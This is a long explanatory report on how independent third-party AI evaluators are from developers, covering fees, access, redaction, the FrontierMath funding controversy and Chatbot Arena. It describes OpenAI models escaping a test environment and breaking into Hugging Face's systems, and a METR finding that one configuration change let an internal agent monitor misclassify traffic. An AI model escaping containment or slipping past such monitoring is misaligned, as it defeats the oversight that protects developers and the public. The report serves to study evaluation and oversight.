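# How independent are outside AI evaluators from the developers they evaluate?

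## What outside evaluators need from AI developers, and how that need can bias their work

An outside evaluator, also called a third-party evaluator, is an organisation that tests or reviews an AI developer's models or practices but is not part of that developer. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a handful of specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Their findings matter because most of what the public learns about a new model's risks comes from the company that sells it.

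Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to do their work, and sometimes they take its money. Either is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal connection that could bias an evaluator's judgment or make others reasonably doubt it. The worry is evaluator capture, in which the evaluator's work serves the developer's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. A conflict of interest doesn't prove capture, and much of the disagreement about AI evaluation is over how strongly a conflict suggests it.

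### What evaluators do, and what they need for it

The simplest job is running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If the model is already on sale, an evaluator can often do this as an ordinary paying customer. Even so, few results are cross-checked. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers 101,955 reported results on 5,816 models, covering 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Of those pairs, 98.2% have results from only one party, and just 180 have results from both a developer and an outsider.

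Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation. The evaluator typically gets access through an API, a software interface for sending prompts to the model and receiving its answers. Evaluators sometimes need a version that is not for sale, because a customer version that refuses every question about pathogens gives them little idea of what it could explain if someone got round the refusal. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, developers frequently supply its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

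Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer describes the dangers of its models and argues that its safeguards are adequate. The reviewer checks the report against the underlying evidence and judges whether its conclusions follow. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes this sharply from testing, because a reviewer weighs facts that mostly came from the company instead of producing new ones, and it suggests that the two jobs may call for quite different skills. One purpose of such a review is to turn private evidence into conclusions that the reviewer can share, but the public has to trust the reviewer because it never sees that evidence.

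Embedded evaluation gives outside evaluators the most access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation, typically in the developer's own offices. The paper dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single configuration setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This finding is a strong argument for access, because prompting from outside would not have revealed the flaw.

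Even evaluators who work on site at a developer may have limited access. In July and August 2026, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

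### The September 2026 pledges

Within weeks of that investigation, embedded evaluation went from a pilot to a public commitment. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Its first step commits Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. He argues in part that a company's own disclosure has a limit, however long the documents get. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his admission that "we are still the ones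 choosing what to include and omit". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later made a similar commitment.

The second pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came on 29 September. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, to partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and to have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

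Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own. That seems to overstate the similarity. An auditor could use documents and interviews to check within a few weeks whether controls work, whereas Amodei promises a standing team that sees what employees see. But under both pledges the company picks its evaluator and negotiates the terms, which matters more for independence than this difference does.

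### The channels of dependence

Fees are the most familiar potential source of bias. If a developer pays for each piece of work, an evaluator known for reporting bad results can expect less of it. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, charges its partners at least what industry consultants would charge, puts any profit back into its mission (mainly its public research) and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship. The pricing rule is a sensible way to avoid subsidising companies by accident, but it also means that commissioned work helps pay for everything else Epoch does. Losing a client would therefore reduce funding for that other work too.

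Some evaluators refuse fees from developers but accept free tokens, the chunks of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model. METR takes no cash from developers but does use free tokens and negotiated access. For its autumn 2026 work inside Anthropic, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether the provider can take a resource away at its own discretion. Classifying twelve African evaluation projects, they counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but credits from a provider as only partly so. Free tokens belong in the same category as the credits. Whether they give the developer leverage depends on the evaluator's budget, because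 an evaluator that could pay the retail price has little to fear from losing them.

Money cannot replace access to an unreleased model or a company's internal logs, so control over renewing that access probably gives developers more influence over evaluators than fees or tokens do. Developers release new models every few months, and an evaluator that loses access after a harsh report can no longer test them before release. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on people who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR has dealt with its dependence on developers' money but can still test unreleased models only as long as the companies that own them allow it. Evaluators have more reason to protect their access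 when it is scarce, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, warned that outside evaluators already face significant access constraints and that rising security requirements will tighten them.

Developers can also control what an evaluator publishes. A redaction right lets the developer remove information from a report before it appears. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But without the redacted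 evidence, readers cannot check METR's judgment, including whether it was too lenient. Contracts could go further. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published, in which case the public might never learn that there were any.

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it now. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues discuss similar cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but mainly to stop them from carrying trade secrets to a developer's competitors. A rule aimed at bias would instead have to cover jobs at the developer they evaluated.

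Social ties are harder to assess. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* places METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in one "AI safety" community, to which its writer also belongs, and argues that this community's flagship project has ended up helping AI companies. It criticizes the project as a whole more than it accuses evaluators of slanting reports. Shared membership could bias a report in either direction. Evaluators may hesitate to embarrass former colleagues, but those who entered the field because they fear a catastrophe have some motive to find danger.

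An evaluator that turns down developers' money has to find other donors, who may hold stakes in developers themselves. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, all seven co-founders of Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would give away 80% of their wealth. The essay projects a total of up to $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. The pledge names no recipients, and the idea that evaluators might receive some of the money is a guess based on the founders' long ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the existing funding for AI safety. If evaluators did receive some of it, the amount would rise and fall with the value of a company they evaluate. Evaluators can also have their own investments. Epoch AI, for example, keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio.

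Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a test of independence: evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity and financial conditions are clear enough. But no embedded evaluator has operational independence, taken literally, because the work consists of using the host's systems with the host's permission.

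### Shading by the evaluator, selection by the developer

These ties can distort what the public learns in two ways. The first is shading, in which an evaluator softens, narrows, delays or omits a finding because of what the developer might do in return. The second is selection, in which the developer chooses whom to invite, whom to invite back and whose results to cite. Selection can skew the record even if every evaluator is honest.

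A small calculation shows when shading is tempting. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an evaluator has an unwelcome finding. Let p be the added chance of losing access if it publishes the finding in full, and V the value of that access. Let q be the chance that someone exposes the shading, and R the loss of reputation that would follow. Publishing in full costs pV on average and shading costs qR, so the evaluator gains by shading when

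pV > qR.

Suppose that reporting a finding in full, rather than shading it, adds 20 percentage points to an evaluator's risk of losing access it values at 10 units. Suppose also that shading has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would do the evaluator 20 units of harm. The expected loss is then 2 units from full reporting and 1 unit from shading, so shading comes out ahead by one unit. The result flips if the chance of exposure rises above 10%, or if the added risk of losing access falls below 10 percentage points.

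This calculation doesn't include fees, and an evaluator that takes no money can still have a very large V. Embedded access plausibly raises V further. Heavy redaction lowers q, because outsiders who can't see the evidence will struggle to spot a softened sentence about it. The scarcity of second testers also lowers q. But an embedded team's hosts know what the team saw, and one of them might talk. The calculation also leaves out conscience. An evaluator who counts dishonesty itself as a loss of more than one unit will publish, and there are surely many such people. The inequality describes a temptation, not how often evaluators give in to it.

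A developer's choice of which evaluators to rehire can bias later evaluations even when no evaluator is tempted to soften their findings. In a second illustration, again with invented numbers, 100 evaluators examine the same borderline model and all report exactly what they think. Half are strict and would flag such a model 80% of the time, while the rest are lenient and would flag it 20% of the time. The developer then rehires only those who raised no flag.

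| | At the start | Raise a flag | Raise no flag and keep the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluators | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Lenient evaluators | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Lenient share | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The share of lenient evaluators has risen from 50% to 80%. The average chance of flagging a borderline model was 50% among the original evaluators and is 32% among those who remain. A second round under the same rule would leave about 2 strict evaluators and 32 lenient ones. No evaluator has softened a finding, so an investigator who interviewed all of them under oath would find no misconduct.

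The rehiring rule in this example is extreme, but a milder one would also raise the share of lenient evaluators. If the developer also kept half of those who raised a flag, the lenient share would still reach 60%. This can happen without cynicism on the developer's part, because its staff may sincerely believe that the strict evaluators raise false alarms, or may just find them tiresome to work with.

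Developers have discretion over external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote published safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on third-party replication of tests, because the company committed only to working with outsiders and left the decision to its leadership. Legal duties don't necessarily remove this discretion. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must have an independent third-party audit every year, but the developer hires the auditor.

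A company could use its discretion to invite its toughest critics. Anthropic arguably moved some way in that direction by letting in METR, which then publicly reported how much evidence Anthropic had withheld. The market is also much smaller than the one in the illustration. Developers that want a credible name on their reports have only a few specialised groups to choose from and can't easily shop around, which gives those groups some bargaining power. But few developers take part, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate.

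Shading and selection have to be detected in different ways. Someone might catch shading by comparing an evaluator's draft with its published report. Detecting selection requires knowing which evaluators the developer considered, which it turned away and which it never asked back, and no single report contains that information. Selection can also lead to shading, because evaluators who see strict colleagues lose work will raise their own estimate of p.

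### Who pays for the evaluations that developers cite

The most direct attempt to measure these ties is a 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and risks. The researchers traced all 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166, or a little over two per card.

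The same few outside groups evaluate one developer after another, and in some cases a developer had funded a group that helped evaluate it. The groups' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and researchers found it significantly more concentrated than chance allocation alone would produce. When a few funders support most of the field, displeasing one of them could affect many evaluators at once. But funding from a philanthropic or government source with no stake in a developer could also allow an evaluator to refuse the developer's money.

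The study maps only the ties between evaluators and developers, so it can't show whether anyone softened a finding. Developers also shaped its sample, because a system card cites only the evaluations that the developer chose to include. If a company commissioned a test and then left it out, that test is missing from the sample of 519. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a three-week investigation.

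The researchers also stress that their network is limited to what evaluators and funders disclose. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, under a contract that kept the funding secret. A network built from public disclosures would have missed that payment until it was disclosed.

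## FrontierMath: a benchmark funded by OpenAI under a contract that kept the funding secret

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of several hundred original problems from most branches of modern mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A computer then marks the answer right or wrong, so nobody has to read a proof.

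Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, is research-level mathematics.

Almost all FrontierMath problems are private. A model trained on a problem and its answer can later repeat the answer without being able to do the mathematics. Researchers call this contamination. Epoch advertised its problems as new and unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination, but that depended on who had copies.

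### How the funding became public

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2% of its problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model, and reported a score of 25.2%. Few outsiders could check the figure, because OpenAI was giving access only to researchers who wanted to help test o3's safety, as noted by Simon Willison, who live-blogged the announcement.

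Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's role on the day OpenAI announced o3, when it added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say in that sentence that OpenAI owned the problems or that it had the solutions to most of them.

Those facts became public a month later. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained in a forum post that the mathematicians had not been told. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported the reaction. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about human-level AI, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know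 whether OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Fortune asked OpenAI a similar question but had received no answer when it published Meyer's article on 21 January.

### What the agreements covered

Epoch set out most of the terms later that month, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had approached several potential funders before it settled on OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. The arrangement with OpenAI had these parts:

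- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set, meaning test questions that Epoch keeps at least partly from the developer so that it can check the developer's score independently.
- Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the problems or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
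- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement. It was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.
- OpenAI promised not to train its models on the material. Besiroglu described this promise as a verbal agreement.

Epoch says it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, while The Decoder describes the clause as a ban that lasted until the o3 announcement. A permission rule is arguably worse, because it let OpenAI choose the date. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement. For about six weeks, FrontierMath built a reputation as an independent test, and then OpenAI, which had secretly funded it, announced a record score on it.

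The verbal promise about training was weak protection, even if OpenAI kept it, because without a written version nobody outside can say what counted as training. A company can leave the problems out of its training data and still test every experimental model on them, keeping whichever methods raise the score. Like training on the problems, this would make the final score a poor guide to the model's general ability, and it is unclear whether a promise about "training" forbids it.

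The second bullet is some evidence of Epoch's independence. OpenAI paid for ownership, copies and secrecy about its role, but it got no veto over Epoch's results, a freedom Epoch used within months.

### The holdout set

Epoch's early statements about the holdout set contradicted each other. Besiroglu wrote in his apology that a set unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing it. He believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce, who compiled the statements as they appeared, pointed out on 19 January that the set did not yet exist. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set to check o3 against when OpenAI announced the model's score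 of 25.2%.

Epoch later completed the set, and its terms for Tier 4 were stricter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives exact figures for the problems that remained private after Epoch published a few as samples.

| | What OpenAI had | What Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A large share of the problems and solutions | No finished holdout set |
| Late January 2025 | The statements of all the commissioned problems and most of the solutions | The solutions to 50 problems, in a set that Epoch was still finalising |
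| At the release of GPT-5.4, Tiers 1–3 | All 290 statements and 237 solutions | 53 solutions |
| At the release of GPT-5.4, Tier 4 | 28 of 48 problems, with solutions | 20 problems, with solutions |

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer dismissed the January 2025 plan as an illusion. He argued that OpenAI, which would receive the statements of the 50 problems, could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the mathematicians who wrote them. This is possible, but it would take a deliberate and fairly expensive fraud. Holding back only the solutions still guards against a more ordinary failure, in which a file of answers gets into the training data unnoticed.

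The Tier 4 terms mostly meet Romer's objection, because OpenAI gets neither the statements nor the solutions for 20 of those problems. But to test a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, Epoch has to send it the problems, so OpenAI receives a held-out statement the first time Epoch uses it. Epoch evidently takes this kind of leak seriously. It tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

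### Epoch's own test of o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its result on 18 April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that the model scored about 10%. That is well under half the score OpenAI had announced in December.

There are four plausible explanations for the gap, and more than one may be true.

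**The model had changed.** OpenAI used a prerelease version in December. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had since optimised o3 for cost and general usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview. A similar drop on another organisation's test makes it less likely that the FrontierMath gap was caused by something specific to that benchmark.

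**OpenAI may have used more computing power.** Epoch lists this as a possible reason for the gap. Models of this kind tend to do better when they can reason for longer or make several attempts, and Epoch's own limits were fairly tight at the time. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit for each problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out, though that doesn't prove that o3 ran out in April.

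**The test setup was different.** The software around a model determines which tools it can use and how it submits an answer. Epoch suggests that OpenAI's setup may have been more powerful, but Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test and can only guess.

**The problems were different.** OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch used the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version. But unless Epoch dropped or changed many of the early problems, some of the gap must have come from the model, the computing power or the setup. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 earlier problems, a model that solved those 45 again and failed every added problem would have scored nearly 16%.

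All of this could have happened without anyone being dishonest. But the December figure was a poor guide to the product customers eventually got, and at the time only someone with access to both the prerelease model and the problems could have discovered that.

### Did OpenAI train on the problems?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the benchmark's solutions to raise its score. The suspicion arises because OpenAI had the solutions and a motive to use them, since a jump from 2% to 25% made headlines.

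Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, and had not trained on anything derived from the benchmark or aimed at it. According to his statement, which bruce reproduces, OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version for the announcement. If that is accurate, OpenAI neither trained these models on the problems nor used them to steer development. But the statement comes from an OpenAI employee, and outsiders haven't had the training records needed to check it. It also covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has kept its copy of the benchmark while developing many later models.

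Glazer also argued that the score was believable because OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. Romer thought this was naive. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, whereas a technology company may only need the lie to hold until it has beaten its competitors. This is a reasonable argument against relying on reputation alone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lied, and Romer offered no direct evidence that it had.

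The low score in April is mild evidence against the crudest form of cheating. OpenAI eventually had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorised many of them should have scored much higher than 10%.

Comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the rest is a more direct test, since a model that had learned the answers should do worse where OpenAI lacked them. Epoch has published this comparison for two later OpenAI models. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. But on Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out.

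The Tier 4 results are more informative because OpenAI lacked even the statements of the held-out problems there, and both models did better on those problems than on the others. This gives some reassurance about those two models, but less than it seems to. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, a standard calculation shows that the 10-point gap there is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favor of the others. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Comparing the same two groups for a model from a company that never had the problems would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. None of these results bears on the December 2024 version of o3, the one people were arguing about.

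### What the arrangement damaged

The contributors have the clearest complaint. Epoch concedes that many of them did not know who was sponsoring the work. Its contract kept it from naming OpenAI but let it tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, so the contract doesn't explain why many of them heard nothing at all. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the complaint that The Decoder summarises, most believed that only Epoch would use the problems. Some mathematicians would presumably have declined to write problems for an AI developer, though nobody knows how many. The contributors who weren't told would have lost the chance to decide even if OpenAI had never opened the files.

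The arrangement was also unfair to other developers. OpenAI can run most of the benchmark privately, as often as it likes, and study each failure, while its competitors have to go through Epoch. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early. Frequent private testing is useful even if OpenAI keeps the promise about training. This advantage has not driven competitors away, though. Epoch evaluated xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath for payment in 2025, and Google DeepMind had it evaluate a mathematics system on the benchmark in 2026.

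The funding may not have been the biggest problem for the validity of the scores. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. In the corrected version, released in June, Epoch had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. A model can lose marks for good mathematics when an answer key is wrong or a problem statement is faulty, so the errors affected every developer's score, regardless of who funded the benchmark.

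Secrecy probably made those errors harder to find, since outsiders couldn't read the problems. It also made the scores hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that many problems turned out to need few new ideas, so people who can't see the problems can't tell what a rise from 30% to 60% would mean. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini, a smaller model, fit this argument. OpenAI reported that, with a Python tool, o3-mini solved over 32% of all the problems and more than 28% of those in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time. The closeness of these scores suggests that the tiers were a poor measure of how difficult problems were for the model.

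The errors in the old answer key offer a way to check for contamination after the fact. A model that had learned the key should have reproduced some of its wrong answers, and more often on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch has years of saved model answers and a list of the mistakes, so the test would take little effort. A model can easily reach some of the wrong answers without having seen the key, by making the same mistake as the problem's author, so Epoch would need other companies' models for comparison.

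Epoch damaged trust in itself twice, first by staying silent about its sponsor while presenting the benchmark as uncontaminated, and then by giving the impression, while apologising for that silence, that a working holdout set already existed. The second failure may have been only loose wording under pressure, but the holdout set was the one safeguard that could have settled the argument about o3.

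### What Epoch changed

Besiroglu said that Epoch should have "pushed harder for the ability to be transparent" when it negotiated with OpenAI. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public proactively. It also contacted the mathematicians individually.

Epoch has largely kept to this where outsiders can check. FrontierMath's results pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Next to its results for Grok 4, Epoch states that xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, and that it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, which a client would not have wanted published, although connection failures on 8 of the 48 problems probably lowered the score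 somewhat.

The terms have also changed. In July 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch developed the set independently and is its sole owner. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Nobody had solved the problems when Epoch chose them, so no sponsor could hold an answer key. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone, and at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers can privately check as many attempts as they like, so OpenAI again had an advantage over its competitors, but this time they could remove it by buying access too.

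*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems from a public website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The questions are public and there are no answers to hide, so readers don't have to trust Epoch or a developer to tell them whether a Lean proof is correct. This design works only for questions that can be stated formally. It also tests the ability to make discoveries, which is not quite what FrontierMath set out to measure.

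### Who funds Epoch now

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and commercial engagements, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. Coefficient Giving's listed grants since 2022 total about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the value of all donations for which Epoch gives an amount. They include $22.7 million for general support in October 2026.

OpenAI appears three times on Epoch's list of commercial partners. It paid for the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it paid for a FrontierMath "data audit" and a verifier for the Open Problems. The list also includes Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, government bodies and investment firms. Epoch says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and that before taking on a partner it asks whether it will have full editorial independence.

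This is far more than the public knew in November 2024. It still leaves out how much each commercial partner paid, so readers can't work out what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI. Given the size of the grants, the share is probably small by now, and Epoch could likely survive losing OpenAI as a client. Epoch was in a weaker position when it negotiated the FrontierMath contract. Its largest grant from Coefficient Giving in 2024 was $4.1 million.

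Besides its funding, OpenAI has a hold over FrontierMath because it owns the original Tiers 1 to 3 problems. Epoch needs OpenAI's written consent to show them to another auditor or a rival developer, and no grant to Epoch changes that. The data audit is also a little awkward, because a company whose models take the test has an interest in which disputed answers get corrected. Epoch said that a thorough human review would follow the AI-assisted one, and both the number of changes and the old scores are public, which limits how far anyone could skew the results unnoticed.

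### How Epoch has reported on OpenAI's models since

Epoch's later reports on OpenAI's models are mixed, and several include details that a company's marketing department would have left out. For example, after testing GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, Epoch announced a new record of 13%, then added that the model had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem and that the difference was not statistically significant.

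Epoch's report on GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, even though OpenAI had given Epoch access to the model before release. Epoch reported record scores of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. The model solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but Epoch's preliminary analysis was that it had found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, which let it skip much of the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro made no progress on the unsolved problems, apart from some observations on one that the problem's author considered relatively uninteresting.

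OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked it first on Epoch's overall capabilities index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167, and the headline includes this weaker result.

These reports don't look like the work of an evaluator protecting a client. But they are limited evidence, since they show only what Epoch chose to publish, and a critical remark in a report about a record score does OpenAI little harm. The April 2025 result is stronger evidence. It directly undercut OpenAI's best-known claim about a product the company had just launched, and Epoch published it three months after the scandal, while OpenAI was still commissioning work from it.

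OpenAI still puts FrontierMath at the front of its announcements. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* opens with a score of 98% on Tier 4, which OpenAI describes as saturating the benchmark. The accompanying table of results caused a small scandal. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that Fable 5.1's score on one test was 87.8% on the afternoon of 3 September, fell to 78% within three hours, and rose to 83% the next day. 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026) identifies the test as FrontierMath Tier 4.

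The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and the three percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The competitor's score changed by as many as four problems, while the score of OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by one problem and then returned to its original level. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes came after the page had gone live. They may have been honest corrections. Because the problems are private, an ordinary reader couldn't run the test to check which figure was right.

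Epoch ran its Erdős benchmark on five models, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra again came first, solving two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

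## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking that depends on the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It has no answer key for a developer to obtain. Researchers at UC Berkeley and several other universities launched it in 2023. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that, by April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

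### How votes become a ranking

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the user votes, and that votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a user prefers model i to model j is

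P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Chatbot Arena calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, users are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time if it leads by 100 points, and about 51% if it leads by 10. The method can also compare models that haven't faced each other, using their results against shared opponents.

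Arena depends on developers mainly for unreleased models, which help attract voters. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invests in Arena, says people use the site because it gives them free access to the newest models, often before general release. In return, developers get free testers and the testers' conversations.

### Private tests and selective publication

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed case that these arrangements distort the ranking. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Because the public records left out unreleased models, they also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model to identify itself.

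They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under codenames and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, while the start-up Reka had one and academic labs had none. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a launch, so the counts may exaggerate how much more Meta usually tested than its rivals.

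The researchers also have a conflict of interest. Eight of the thirteen work for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after one of their models seemed to get too few battles.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

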